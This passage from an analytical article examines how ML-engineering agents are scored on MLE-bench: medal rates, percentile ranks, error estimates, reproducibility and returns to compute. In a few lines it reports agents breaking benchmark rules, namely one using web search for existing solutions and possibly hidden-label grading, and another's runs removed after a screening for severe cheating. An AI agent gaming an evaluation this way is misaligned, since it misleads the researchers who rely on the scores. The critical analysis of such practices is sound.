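The benchmark's maintainers name three competitions in which very little separates the top score from the median. One is the toxic comments contest in the table, and the other two come from Kaggle's practice series on tabular data. On toxic comments, a gain of 0.0056 takes an entrant from the median to bronze, and another 0.0010 takes them to gold. Someone who wanted a filter for toxic comments would hardly notice such differences. All three competitions are among the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite, so together they account for nearly 14 percentage points of the medal rate. The cactus contest has the same problem, since all three of its medals require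 a score that is perfect to four decimal places.

A narrow gap between bronze and the median is harder to interpret when the test set is small. MLE-bench uses a fifth of the bird contest's 322 labelled recordings, about 64, as its test set. Bronze is only 0.008 above the median, and a different choice of 64 recordings could plausibly move a score by that much. The gap is wide in the dog breed contest, where the median entrant's error was ten times the bronze threshold.

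On hard tasks, the medal rate misses large improvements. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the example of an agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile and still earns no medal. Their own results include a similar case. In a contest on turning pictures of molecules into chemical notation, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged the 20th percentile after 3 hours, the 58th after 24 and the 69th after 72. The leaderboard appears to have had 875 entries, which would put the bronze cutoff at the 88.7th percentile. The best of the three runs reached 85.9, so the medal rate would show no improvement over the three days.

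### Percentile rank and a reversed ranking

Percentile rank, the share of human entries that a submission beats, records this kind of progress. It can also put two agents in the opposite order from their medal counts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare AIRA2 with CobraAgent, from the company Dalpha, on MLE-bench-30 after 24 hours. The counts below are their percentages converted into runs, with three runs for each of the 30 competitions. The AIRA2 results are for its best version, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

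| Result | CobraAgent | AIRA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 15 runs | 37 runs |
| Silver | 33 runs | 22 runs |
| Bronze | 23 runs | 6 runs |
| No medal | 19 runs | 25 runs |
| Any medal | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| Gold medal rate | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Mean percentile rank | 72.7 | 81.5 |

CobraAgent won more medals, but AIRA2 won more than twice as many golds and had a higher percentile rank. AIRA2 also leads on silver and gold combined, by 65.6% to 53.3%. Among the ten agents in the comparison (counting AIRA2 once), CobraAgent ranks first by medals, second by percentile rank and seventh by golds.

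The averages partly explain this. Even if CobraAgent's 19 runs without a medal had beaten nobody, its 71 medal-winning runs could have averaged a percentile rank of at most about 92. It therefore either did very badly when it missed a medal or won many of its medals at fairly modest ranks, or both. CobraAgent's record may be better for someone who needs an acceptable model on as many problems as possible, but AIRA2's is clearly better for someone who needs the best model obtainable on a given problem, although AIRA2 had eight graphics processors and CobraAgent had one. The medal gap is also small, at 6.7 points, given AIRA2's standard error of 4.7.

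Percentile rank exaggerates tiny differences on crowded leaderboards. On toxic comments, the 0.0056 gap in score between the median and bronze spans about 40 percentile points. An average percentile rank can also be far from the typical result. AIRA2's overall average was 81.5, but it averaged above 85 in 23 of the 30 competitions, below 40 in six, and 59 in one.

The result also depends on how runs without a valid submission are counted in the average. *MLE-World* compares two search methods, Fusion and UCB, over eight hours on 17 competitions. If invalid runs count as zero, Fusion leads 47.2 to 45.1. If they are left out, UCB leads 51.1 to 49.1. On the 44 pairs of runs in which both methods produced a valid file, each averages about 52. Fusion's lead therefore came almost entirely from submitting valid files more often. Counting invalid runs as zero seems right for a measure of the whole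 agent, but it mixes reliability with prediction quality.

### Other ways to score a run

Many teams report the share of submissions that beat the human median. *MLEvolve* (2026), which presents another search agent, reports this share alongside the gold medal rate and a "beat ratio", the average percentage of human competitors the agent beats. The beat ratio is almost the same as percentile rank. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses medals and the median for MLE-bench Lite, but uses a continuous score based on leaderboard position for MLE-Dojo, a similar benchmark.

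All these measures use only the order of the entries. A normalised score uses the distance between them. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) places each run on a scale from the worst human score to the best:

$$\max\left(0,\;100\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{worst human}}{\text{best human}-\text{worst human}}\right)$$

The worst entry on a leaderboard can be so bad that a mediocre entry scores close to the maximum. Suppose the worst entry for the taxi fares had an error of 50 and the best had 2.8. An agent with the median error of 3.6 would then score 98 out of 100, though half of the human entrants did better.

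A more sensible zero is the score for doing no real work. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of how the program around the model affects its results, sets this zero separately for each metric. Where the metric measures how well a model ranks examples, as in the toxic comments contest, the zero is 0.5, the score for random ranking. Where a model has to predict numbers, it is the score for submitting the best single constant for every example. Chan and colleagues used a similar scale, from the sample submission to the gold threshold, when they looked for signs of contamination. On such a scale, the median entrant for toxic comments is 98.6% of the way to gold and the bronze threshold is 99.8% of the way. These figures describe the practical difference much better than percentile ranks of 50 and 90 do. They also suggest that the contest is nearly useless for telling good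 agents apart.

*ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of algorithm design contests, gives each result a "performance" score modeled on chess's Elo ratings. The score typically falls between 0 and 3,500 and depends on the agent's rank and who took part. This could help with MLE-bench's small contests, since 36th place in a strong field should count for more than 36th in a weak one. The paper recommends averaging these scores over problems rather than using the overall rating that human contestants receive, because one exceptional result can inflate that rating.

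### The choice of competitions

The choice of competitions can change the headline figure by more than 20 points. The table below shows medal rates for three agents on the public leaderboard and on MLE-bench-30. MLEvolve had 12 hours per competition in its leaderboard entry, and the other two had 24.

| Agent | Lite (%) | All 75 (%) | MLE-bench-30 (%) | Mean percentile rank on MLE-bench-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
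| PiEvolve | 80.3 | 61.3 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| MLEvolve | 80.3 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 64.1 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 |

PiEvolve and MLEvolve tie on medals on both Lite and the full set, but PiEvolve's percentile rank on the 30-competition set is 10 points lower. It is also lower than ML-Master 2.0's, even though PiEvolve wins more medals than ML-Master 2.0 on all three sets.

Low-complexity competitions make up all of Lite, 29% of the full benchmark and 17% of MLE-bench-30. The change in this mix explains only part of the drop. If PiEvolve had won medals on the 30 at its usual rate for each complexity level, it would have scored

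$$\frac{5\times 80.3+20\times 58.8+5\times 40.0}{30}\approx 59.2$$

It scored 54.4, so the particular competitions cost it about another five points.

Researchers also select their own subsets of the competitions. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* keeps only the tabular tasks and ranks agents by a normalised score. *MLE-World* keeps 17 of the Lite competitions and drops five on which its agents rarely made progress. Dropping those five is a sensible way to save computing time when comparing search methods, but it raises the average. An early claim about AIDE shows how much selection can matter. Weco AI said that AIDE beat more than half of the human competitors on a set of Kaggle data-science contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time beat the median in only about 10% of attempts on MLE-bench, and concluded that MLE-bench's competitions were harder.

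### Which measures to report

The medal rate measures how often an agent reaches a demanding and easily understood standard, and the gold rate helps once most good agents pass that standard. Percentile rank is better for comparing search methods, especially on tasks where no agent wins a medal. A normalised score with a do-nothing baseline seems best for deciding whether a gain would matter to someone using the model. The share of valid submissions should be reported alongside any of these measures.

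Researchers could settle most disputes over the choice of measure without new experiments. Teams on the public leaderboard supply grading reports for their runs, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues took their rivals' figures from published results. *ScienceFlow* gives some of the data needed, a mean score for each of the 75 competitions. A list of every run, with its score, its rank, the number of human entries and whether the submission was valid, would let readers calculate any measure they prefer on any subset they think fair.

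Comparing agents with people fairly will require new experiments. Researchers could retrain the published winning solutions on MLE-bench's reduced training sets and check whether they still earn gold on the new test sets. To separate an agent's skill from the advantage of newer tools, they could also give experienced engineers today's libraries and the same machine and 24-hour limit as the agent.

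## How much scores vary, and whether others can reproduce them

Whichever measure a team reports, it would get a somewhat different figure if it ran the same agent again. The differences come from the agent, the machine and the data, not from grading, which always gives the same file of predictions the same score. They limit what a reader can conclude from a gap between two agents' scores.

### Where the variation comes from

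Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that attempts the same competition twice will write different programs. One run may start with a good approach that another never tries. Neural networks also usually start with random internal numbers and are trained on examples in random order, so even the same program gives slightly different predictions each time. In the toxic comments competition, the bronze and gold thresholds are 0.0010 apart, so these differences can decide which medal a run earns.

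Many agents also pick their validation examples at random, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues consider a significant source of variance. AIRA2 avoids this by using a fixed split, but its repeated runs therefore can't show how much its results depend on that split. The benchmark's test sets are fixed too, so repeated runs can't show how much any agent's score depends on the test examples, such as the roughly 64 recordings in the bird contest.

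Machine and outside-service faults can also make runs fail. *MARS* reports a valid-submission rate of 89.4 ± 8.4% for AIRA-dojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MLE-bench Lite. With three runs on each of the 22 competitions, the only counts of valid submissions that fit those figures are 22, 21 and 16, one for each set of 22 runs. Six failures in one set could be bad luck, but a shared technical fault seems at least as likely. Chan and colleagues had to give up testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because the service running it kept blocking its output as recitation.

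Medal rates also depend on which competitions are included. Chan and colleagues reviewed 586 by hand and kept 75, and a different but equally reasonable 75 would have produced different rates. On MLE-bench-30, PiEvolve scored about five points below what its record at each complexity level would predict, which gives some idea of the size of this effect.

### What the standard error covers

The leaderboard's maintainers recommend at least three runs per competition. In practice a team makes three sweeps, each with one run on every competition. It works out the medal rate for each sweep, reports the average, and adds the standard error:

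$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of sweeps and *s* is the standard deviation of their medal rates, which measures how far a sweep's medal rate typically is from the average.

PiEvolve and MLEvolve both have a medal rate of 61.3% on the full benchmark, or an average of 46 medals per sweep. PiEvolve's standard error is 0.77 points, so its three sweeps must have won 45, 46 and 47 medals. MLEvolve's is 1.33 points, so its sweeps won either 44, 47 and 47 or 45, 45 and 48.

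Every sweep uses the same 75 competitions, so this error includes chance in the agent's programs, in training and in the machines, but not in the choice of competitions. It is the right error for someone who wants to know how the same agent would do on the same competitions next time. Chan and colleagues wanted the benchmark to show something broader, how well agents do machine-learning engineering in general. For that purpose the 75 competitions are a sample of the work, and the standard error of a 61.3% medal rate is about

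$$\sqrt{\frac{0.613\times 0.387}{75}}\approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points. A 95% range would run from about 50% to 72%. The formula assumes one run per competition, and three runs reduce the error only slightly, because an agent that wins a medal in a competition once usually wins one there again. The figure is also approximate because Chan and colleagues chose the competitions by hand and not at random.

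Some researchers use a calculation that falls between these two, pooling all the runs (225 for three sweeps of 75 competitions) and treating them as independent. For a 61.3% medal rate, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points. That overstates how much the score would vary if the team repeated its sweeps, because it includes differences in difficulty between competitions, which stay the same. It also understates the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other competitions, because three runs on one competition provide much less information than one run on each of three competitions.

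| Calculation | PiEvolve (points) | MLEvolve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the three sweep averages | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| All 225 runs pooled | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Competitions as a sample, three runs each | about 5.5 | about 5.3 |

Three sweeps are also too few to give a good estimate of how much scores vary between sweeps. A 95% range normally extends about two standard errors either way, but with only three values it extends 4.3. PiEvolve's range for the same 75 competitions is therefore about 58% to 65%, and MLEvolve's is about 56% to 67%. Famou-Agent 2.0 has a leaderboard score of 40.00 ± 0.00 on the high-complexity competitions, which means it won exactly six medals in each of three sweeps, but it would probably not win six every time. At the other extreme, an agent called Thesis has a standard error of 3.6 points on the full benchmark. Some of this difference may reflect how consistent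 the agents are, but much of it could be chance.

### Two kinds of error in one table

Published comparisons sometimes put different kinds of error side by side. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report medal rates on MLE-bench-30 of 72.2 ± 4.7% for AIRA2 and 78.9 ± 1.1% for CobraAgent. Because the two ± figures measure different kinds of error, they don't show that CobraAgent is about four times as consistent.

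The numbers don't support this. AIRA2's 72.2% is 65 medals in 90 runs, and pooling the runs gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.722\times 0.278}{90}}\approx 0.047$$

which matches the 4.7 points in the table. The same calculation for CobraAgent, with 71 medals in 90 runs, gives 4.3 points and not 1.1. An error of 1.1 is what three sweeps with 24, 24 and 23 medals would produce, at 80.0%, 80.0% and 76.7%. CobraAgent's error therefore appears to come from its sweep averages, while AIRA2's comes from pooled runs. With pooled errors for both agents, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, almost as large as the 6.7-point gap. The errors on percentile rank, 3.2 for AIRA2 and 0.7 for CobraAgent, probably differ for the same reason.

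Hambardzumyan and colleagues planned three runs on each of 30 competitions, but the table also gives percentages for two of AIRA2's reduced versions that don't fit 90 runs. They fit 101 runs for the version without Hidden Consistent Evaluation, and 85 for the version in which workers start from scratch instead of building on earlier programs. Some competitions probably had more runs than others and so counted for more in the average. This is unlikely to overturn the finding that removing Hidden Consistent Evaluation has a large effect, but it makes small differences between versions harder to trust.

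*AutoMLGen* (2025), a paper on another search agent, reports three-run averages and single-run results in the same table, marking the single runs with an asterisk. Results for the other agents come from the leaderboard or from those agents' own papers. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, as long as readers don't rank agents by differences of a few points.

### Best of several attempts

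Since runs differ, an agent that makes several attempts at a competition has a better chance of winning a medal in at least one of them. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If an agent has made *n* runs on a competition and *c* of them won medals, Chan and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average the result over competitions. The lower term counts the ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and the upper term counts the picks that contain no medal. Suppose 4 of 16 runs won a medal. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight runs, and 495 of them include none of the four winners. The estimate is therefore

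$$1-\frac{495}{12{,}870}\approx 0.96$$

In the same data, a single run has a 25% chance of a medal, so an agent given eight attempts at this competition can look almost certain to succeed.

Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times per competition and GPT-4o 36 times, both in the AIDE scaffold. O1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

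The rise in o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight suggests that luck mattered a good deal in some competitions, but that in most of them it had little chance however many attempts it made. If it had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have produced a medal in about 77% of them. If it always won a medal in some competitions and always failed in the rest, extra attempts would have added nothing.

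In these best-of-*k* figures, the grader picks the best attempt using the hidden labels. Someone using the agent on a new problem would have to choose among eight submissions by their validation scores, and would probably get less than 34.1%. Best-of-*k* is fair when a user can easily check which attempt worked, or when the question is whether an agent can do something at all. That question is often what matters for safety, since a person with bad intentions can also make eight attempts. It isn't fair to compare one agent's best of eight, which takes 192 hours at the standard limit, with another's average over single 24-hour runs.

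*ScienceFlow* handles this well by reporting its best-of-three count separately from its medal rate. Its average times to a first medal leave out runs that used all their time and won nothing, so a user should expect to wait longer than these averages.

### Claims from one run per competition

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 85.7%, based on one run on each of seven MLE-bench Lite competitions. The agent won medals in six. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage estimated from a small sample, runs from about 49% to 97%. The best rivals in the comparison won medals in five of the seven, one fewer than the agent.

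The EurekAgent paper groups the 22 Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then samples two easy, two medium and three hard ones, so the seven weren't chosen to suit its agent. Where a rival had several runs, the paper uses the upper end of the rival's range, which favours the rival. EurekAgent's result may be more impressive than the interval suggests, because in two of the three hard competitions, dog breeds and a practice contest on tabular data, earlier agents had won medals only 0.4% of the time. EurekAgent missed only one medal in total, so it must have won a medal in at least one of those two.

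However, it may not have won under the usual rules. Xin and colleagues gave the agent web search and a browser in all their experiments, and they describe using them to find existing open-source solutions, which MLE-bench forbids. Their system also has a grading service that returns official scores while the agent works. If that service used the hidden test labels in these seven competitions, the agent had information that rivals following the standard rules lacked. Repeating the runs wouldn't remove either advantage.

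A single sweep of all 75 competitions is much stronger evidence than seven runs. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports one by Praxist, an agent from the company Sapient Intelligence. Praxist won 60 medals (80.0%), against 55 (73.3%) for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The team ran both agents itself on the same type of hardware and with the same grader, which removes many of the usual problems with comparing published scores. It also states that neither figure measures variation between sweeps.

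Comparing the two agents competition by competition accounts for difficulty, because both faced the same problems. Competitions where both won a medal or both missed don't favour either agent, so only the others can show which is better. In the best case for Praxist, it won a medal everywhere Claude Code did, plus five more. If the agents were equally good, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time. If Praxist instead won 10 medals that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code won 5 that Praxist missed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The medal counts are therefore weak evidence that Praxist is better.

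The gap in gold medals, 49 to 34, is larger than the gap in total medals. Even if the agents differed on gold in 39 competitions, a gap of at least 15 would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. But the conditions may not have been equal. Five of Claude Code's competitions, as many as the entire gap in total medals, have no score after a screening for severe cheating and count as failures.

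The Praxist team reported the highest-scoring "official attempt" in each competition that passed the team's own integrity check, which rejected 90,423 attempts over the whole campaign. If "official" means scored by the benchmark's grader, as seems likely, then hidden test scores helped to choose the submissions, and the 80.0% is closer to a best-of-many figure than to a normal medal rate. The comparison with Claude Code would be fair only if Claude Code had a similar choice among graded attempts.

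### How many runs a five-point difference needs

Suppose two agents really differ by five points on the same 75 competitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each agent needs roughly

$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

sweeps, where *s* is the standard deviation between sweeps and *d* is the difference, both in percentage points. MLEvolve's three sweeps have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which gives 3.3. The formula runs slightly low for such small numbers, so four or five sweeps would be safer. For ML-Master 2.0, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the answer is 12 or 13.

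The recommended three sweeps are therefore somewhat too few to detect a five-point difference between agents with steady scores, and far too few when scores vary more. Each sweep takes 1,800 GPU-hours at the default settings, so most teams are unlikely to run many more.

MLE-bench Lite is cheaper to run but noisier, since each medal is worth 4.5 points. *MARS* reports that AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 53.0% on Lite, with a standard error of 6.1 points over three sweeps, which implies a standard deviation of 10.6 points. If that figure is right, detecting a five-point difference between two agents would take about 70 sweeps of each. Three sweeps are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, but a difference of one or two medals on Lite is clearly weak evidence that one agent is better.

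To learn which agent would do better on other competitions, the researcher needs more competitions, since more sweeps don't help as much. If two agents get different results in one competition out of five, detecting a five-point difference takes about 600 competitions with one run each, eight times as many as MLE-bench has. That figure assumes both agents run on the same competitions, and it would be higher if each agent had its own set.

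PiEvolve, MLEvolve and Famou-Agent 2.0 all score between 59.6% and 61.3%, so their order on the leaderboard is very weak evidence of which is better. The overall rise from 17.1% to 61.3% is about six times its standard error, even if we treat the competitions as a sample. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the rise, although other problems with the benchmark might account for it.

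### Whether others can reproduce the results

A leaderboard entry is easiest to check for someone who already has the agent's submission files, because the grading code is public and always gives the same files the same score. All 26 entries on the April leaderboard also come with grading reports. This evidence shows only that particular files earned particular scores, so finding out whether the agent would produce similar files again requires rerunning it.

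Outsiders can't reproduce the scores of many agents. Twelve of the 26 entries, including seven of the top ten, have no public source code. Some agents also depend on material beyond their code. According to *MARS*, Famou-Agent uses an expert knowledge base, and ML-Master 2.0 first built up knowledge from 407 other Kaggle competitions. A team with the code but not this material would be testing a different agent.

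Most leading agents run on commercial models, which their makers can change or withdraw. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the runs, even with the agent's complete code. Models with published weights, such as Llama 3.1, avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Chan and colleagues published their code for running the agents but left out the part that runs many at once, because it depends on their own computer systems.

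Five of the 26 entries, including both of PiEvolve's, had incomplete sweeps, and the leaderboard counts each missing run as a failure. This seems right, because otherwise a team could raise its score by leaving out the competitions its agent did worst on. But it means that a low score may reflect missing runs. If the same competitions are missing from every sweep, counting them as failures also makes the standard error smaller, even though the agent is no more consistent.

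Even for the 2024 agents, the MLE-bench paper and the leaderboard don't quite agree.

| Scaffold | Model | Paper (%) | Leaderboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9 ± 1.1 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 7.6 ± 1.6 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 0.4 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 4.4 ± 1.4 | 4.9 ± 0.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |

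The paper and the leaderboard give similar average scores except for MLAB, whose medal rate is twice as high on the leaderboard. MLAB won so few medals that this changes no conclusion, but its leaderboard scores at the three complexity levels work out to 1.3% overall, not the 1.6% listed. For OpenHands, the difference is one medal in 225 runs. Its error is much larger in the paper, which appears to calculate it from individual runs, whereas the leaderboard uses sweep averages. OpenHands seems to have won 3, 4 and 4 medals in its three sweeps, so the averages barely differ and the leaderboard's error is small.

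*MARS* reports the most useful rerun. Its developers at Google Cloud ran AIDE and AIRA-dojo themselves, giving both agents the same language model, one A100 graphics processor and 24 hours.

| Source | AIDE (%) | AIRA-dojo (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard: o1-preview for AIDE, o3 for AIRA-dojo | 17.1 ± 0.6 | 31.6 ± 0.8 | 14.5 |
| *MARS*: Gemini 2.5 Pro for both | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 1.3 |
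| *MARS*: Gemini 3 Pro Preview for both | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 5.4 |

Most of AIRA-dojo's lead over AIDE disappears when *MARS* reruns both agents with the same model and machine. The remaining gaps of 1.3 and 5.4 points have standard errors of about 1.3 and 3.5, so the rerun doesn't establish that AIRA-dojo is better. Much of its lead on the leaderboard probably comes from using a stronger model than AIDE. *MARS* presents a competing agent, so it may not show its rivals at their best, but that would apply to both AIRA-dojo and AIDE.

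The rerun doesn't show whether AIRA-dojo's 31.6% is reproducible, because it used a different model and apparently different hardware. It is a fairer test of the *MARS* agent, which scored 56.0 ± 1.5% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview under the same conditions. MARS led AIRA-dojo's rerun score by 18 points, about six times the standard error for these 75 competitions, so a difference between scaffolds can remain clear in a controlled comparison.

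A score can be reported with the wrong model, as may have happened in *AIRA2*. The paper gives AIRA-dojo a medal rate of 25.8% on MLE-bench-30 and lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview as its model. *MARS* reports rates for AIRA-dojo with that model at each complexity level, and these imply a score of about 34% on the same 30 competitions. AIRA-dojo's leaderboard entry with o3 implies about 27%. The 30 competitions may have been unusually hard for AIRA-dojo, but it seems more likely that the 25.8% comes from the older o3 runs. If so, part of AIRA2's lead over its predecessor comes from a newer model.

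## What more time, hardware and model use buy

Agents run on MLE-bench with very different resources, so their medal rates can be hard to compare even when each had 24 hours. *DataMaster* (2026), whose agent improves the training data for a fixed model, ran four MLE-bench Lite competitions at once on each GPU. AIRA2 used eight GPUs for each competition, 32 times DataMaster's quarter of a GPU. How much the extra hardware helps depends on the agent. Those tested in 2024 mostly couldn't turn more computing into better predictions, but some later ones can.

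### From the 2024 experiments to 2026

GPT-4o with AIDE raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24. That is between two and three more medals across the 75 competitions. The extra 76 hours per competition add up to 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly 2,500 for each additional medal. For this experiment, Chan and colleagues also raised the cap on candidate solutions tenfold, to 5,000, and graded the agent's best program after every hour. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more only slowly. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE does not always pick its best program.

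Adding GPUs made no measurable difference. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of runs without a GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5% with one and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. It is more surprising that the agent did about as well without a GPU, since neural networks usually train far faster on one. GPT-4o probably won most of its medals in competitions where small models are good enough.

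By early 2026, extra time bought more. PiEvolve has two leaderboard entries with the same models, one at 12 hours and one at 24.

| PiEvolve | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | All 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 74.2 | 45.6 | 35.6 | 52.0 |
| 24 hours | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 |

PiEvolve's second 12 hours added seven medals per sweep, five of them in medium-complexity competitions. With one GPU per competition, that is about 130 GPU-hours per additional medal, far fewer than GPT-4o needed. This is partly because PiEvolve's extra hours came earlier in the run, when gains are easier. Both entries had incomplete sweeps, so the gap may also partly reflect which runs finished.

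Easy competitions offer less room for improvement. *ScienceFlow* reports that its agent had produced at least one medal-winning solution in 77.3% of MLE-bench Lite competitions by 12 hours and 80.3% by 24, a difference of less than one medal. The median time to a first medal was 2.1 hours in the toxic comments contest and 5.2 hours in one on diagnosing eye disease. Two reduced versions of the agent gained nothing in the second 12 hours. One couldn't return to saved states of its work, and the other had no controller to stop unpromising jobs.

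### AIRA2 with one, four and eight GPUs

AIRA2, published in March 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on time and hardware. Each of its workers has its own Nvidia H200 GPU, 12 processor cores and 120 GB of RAM. Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the number of workers and recorded results on MLE-bench-30 at three points in 72-hour runs.

| GPUs | Model | Percentile rank at 3 / 24 / 72 hours | Medal rate (%) at 3 / 24 / 72 hours |
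|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.3 / 56.8 / 63.5 | 22.2 / 41.1 / 51.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 56.9 / 71.2 / 76.5 | 37.8 / 55.6 / 62.2 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 / 71.8 / 76.0 | 38.9 / 57.8 / 61.1 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 / 81.5 / 83.1 | 54.4 / 72.2 / 76.7 |

Going from one GPU to four raised the percentile rank at 24 hours by 14.4 points, but going from four to eight added only 0.6. At 72 hours, four GPUs did slightly better than eight. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, too large to tell whether eight GPUs are better than four, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the first few. The gains from extra time and hardware also depend on the rest of the design. Without Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the percentile rank didn't improve after 24 hours, and eight workers that couldn't build on earlier programs scored about the same as a single worker that could.

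Switching to a newer model improved AIRA2's results about as much as giving it eight times the GPU time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 reached nearly the same percentile rank in 3 hours as it did with Gemini 3.0 Pro in 24, though its medal rate was slightly lower, at 54.4% compared with 57.8%.

Returns fell steeply over time, even with the better model. Across its 90 runs, the Gemini 3.1 Pro version had 49 medals after 3 hours, 65 after 24 and 69 after 72. That works out to about 44 GPU-hours per medal for the first 49, 945 for the next 16 and 8,640 for the last four. The number of golds rose from 37 to 47 over the final two days, so the extra time improved the quality of the medals more than their number.

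The improvement also varies widely between competitions. With eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten of the 30 competitions account for about four-fifths of the improvement between 3 and 72 hours. The agent's average percentile rank rose from 49 to 98 in a contest on answering questions from Wikipedia articles, and from 31 to 78 in *Predicting Molecular Properties*. In thirteen competitions it changed by less than five points. In seven of those, the agent was above the 96th percentile after 3 hours and had little room to improve, but in the other six it was still below the 40th after 72. Running the same agent for longer doesn't seem to fix whatever limits it in those six.

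### A formula for the returns

Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarise their results in a formula for the percentile rank *P* that *N* workers reach after *t* hours:

$$P=\frac{100\,g}{g+1},\qquad g=a\,\log(ct+1)\,\log(bN+1)$$

Because of the two logarithms, each additional hour or worker adds less than the one before. The fraction keeps *P* below 100, however large *g* becomes. The constant *c* controls the effect of time, *b* controls the effect of workers, and *a* controls how quickly the score approaches 100. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best fit is *a* = 0.973, *c* = 2.631 and *b* = 4.854.

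For one worker after 24 hours, the formula gives

$$g=0.973\times\log(64.1)\times\log(5.85)\approx 0.973\times 1.807\times 0.767\approx 1.35$$

and *P* = 135/2.35, or about 57. With eight workers the last logarithm becomes log(39.8), or 1.600, so *g* is 2.81 and *P* is about 74. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but only base 10 matches its results. Natural logarithms would give 88 and 94.

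| Workers | 3 hours: formula / actual | 24 hours: formula / actual | 72 hours: formula / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 / 41.3 | 57.4 / 56.8 | 63.0 / 63.5 |
| 4 | 54.7 / 56.9 | 69.7 / 71.2 | 74.4 / 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.6 / 59.9 | 73.8 / 71.8 | 78.0 / 76.0 |

The formula fits closely, accounting for 98% of the variation in the averages used to fit it (R² = 0.98). But at 24 and 72 hours, its predictions are too low for four workers and too high for eight. At 24 hours, it predicts a gain of about four points from going from four workers to eight, but the actual gain was 0.6. The benefit of extra workers may therefore level off sooner than the formula implies.

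A stricter test is to predict results that played no part in the fit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues assumed that *b* depends on how the workers cooperate and not on the language model, so they kept its value for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated the other two constants from runs with one and two workers (*a* = 2.673, *c* = 0.481), then predicted the results for eight. The typical error was 3.6 points. The refitted formula is close at 24 hours (82 predicted, 81.5 actual), but too low at 3 hours (62 predicted, 71.7 actual) and too high at 72 (87 predicted, 83.1 actual). Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the lower *c* to fast early progress followed by a plateau. In this formula, however, a lower *c* spreads the gains over more of the run, which may be why the prediction at 3 hours is too low.

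The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of *C* GPU-hours. The best number of workers is

$$N^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{cC}{b}}$$

rounded to a whole number. For 24 GPU-hours this gives four workers for 6 hours, and for 192 it gives ten workers for about 19 hours. If the budget doubles, both the number of workers and the running time should rise by about 40%. The exact split matters little, since the formula predicts 61 for the best use of 24 GPU-hours and 57 for a single worker running all day. The published results at 96 GPU-hours slightly favour fewer workers. Four workers averaged 71.2 after 24 hours, while eight averaged about 69 after 12.

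These results come from one agent run on 30 competitions, with one to eight workers, for up to three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that the advantage of more parallel workers is specific to their design, in which workers never wait for one another. They also chose a formula in which the score approaches 100 with enough time or workers. The results for individual competitions make this doubtful. On five of the competitions where the Gemini 3.0 Pro version scored below the 40th percentile, including the ones on taxi fares and on bias in detecting toxic comments, its score changed by two points or less between 3 and 72 hours. If those five never improved and every other competition reached 100, the average would be about 87.

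### Agents on unequal budgets

AIRA2 uses eight GPUs, so it gets 192 GPU-hours in a day, while a single-GPU agent gets 24. The table below compares agents on MLE-bench-30. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that all of them used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Agent | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours | Mean percentile rank | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
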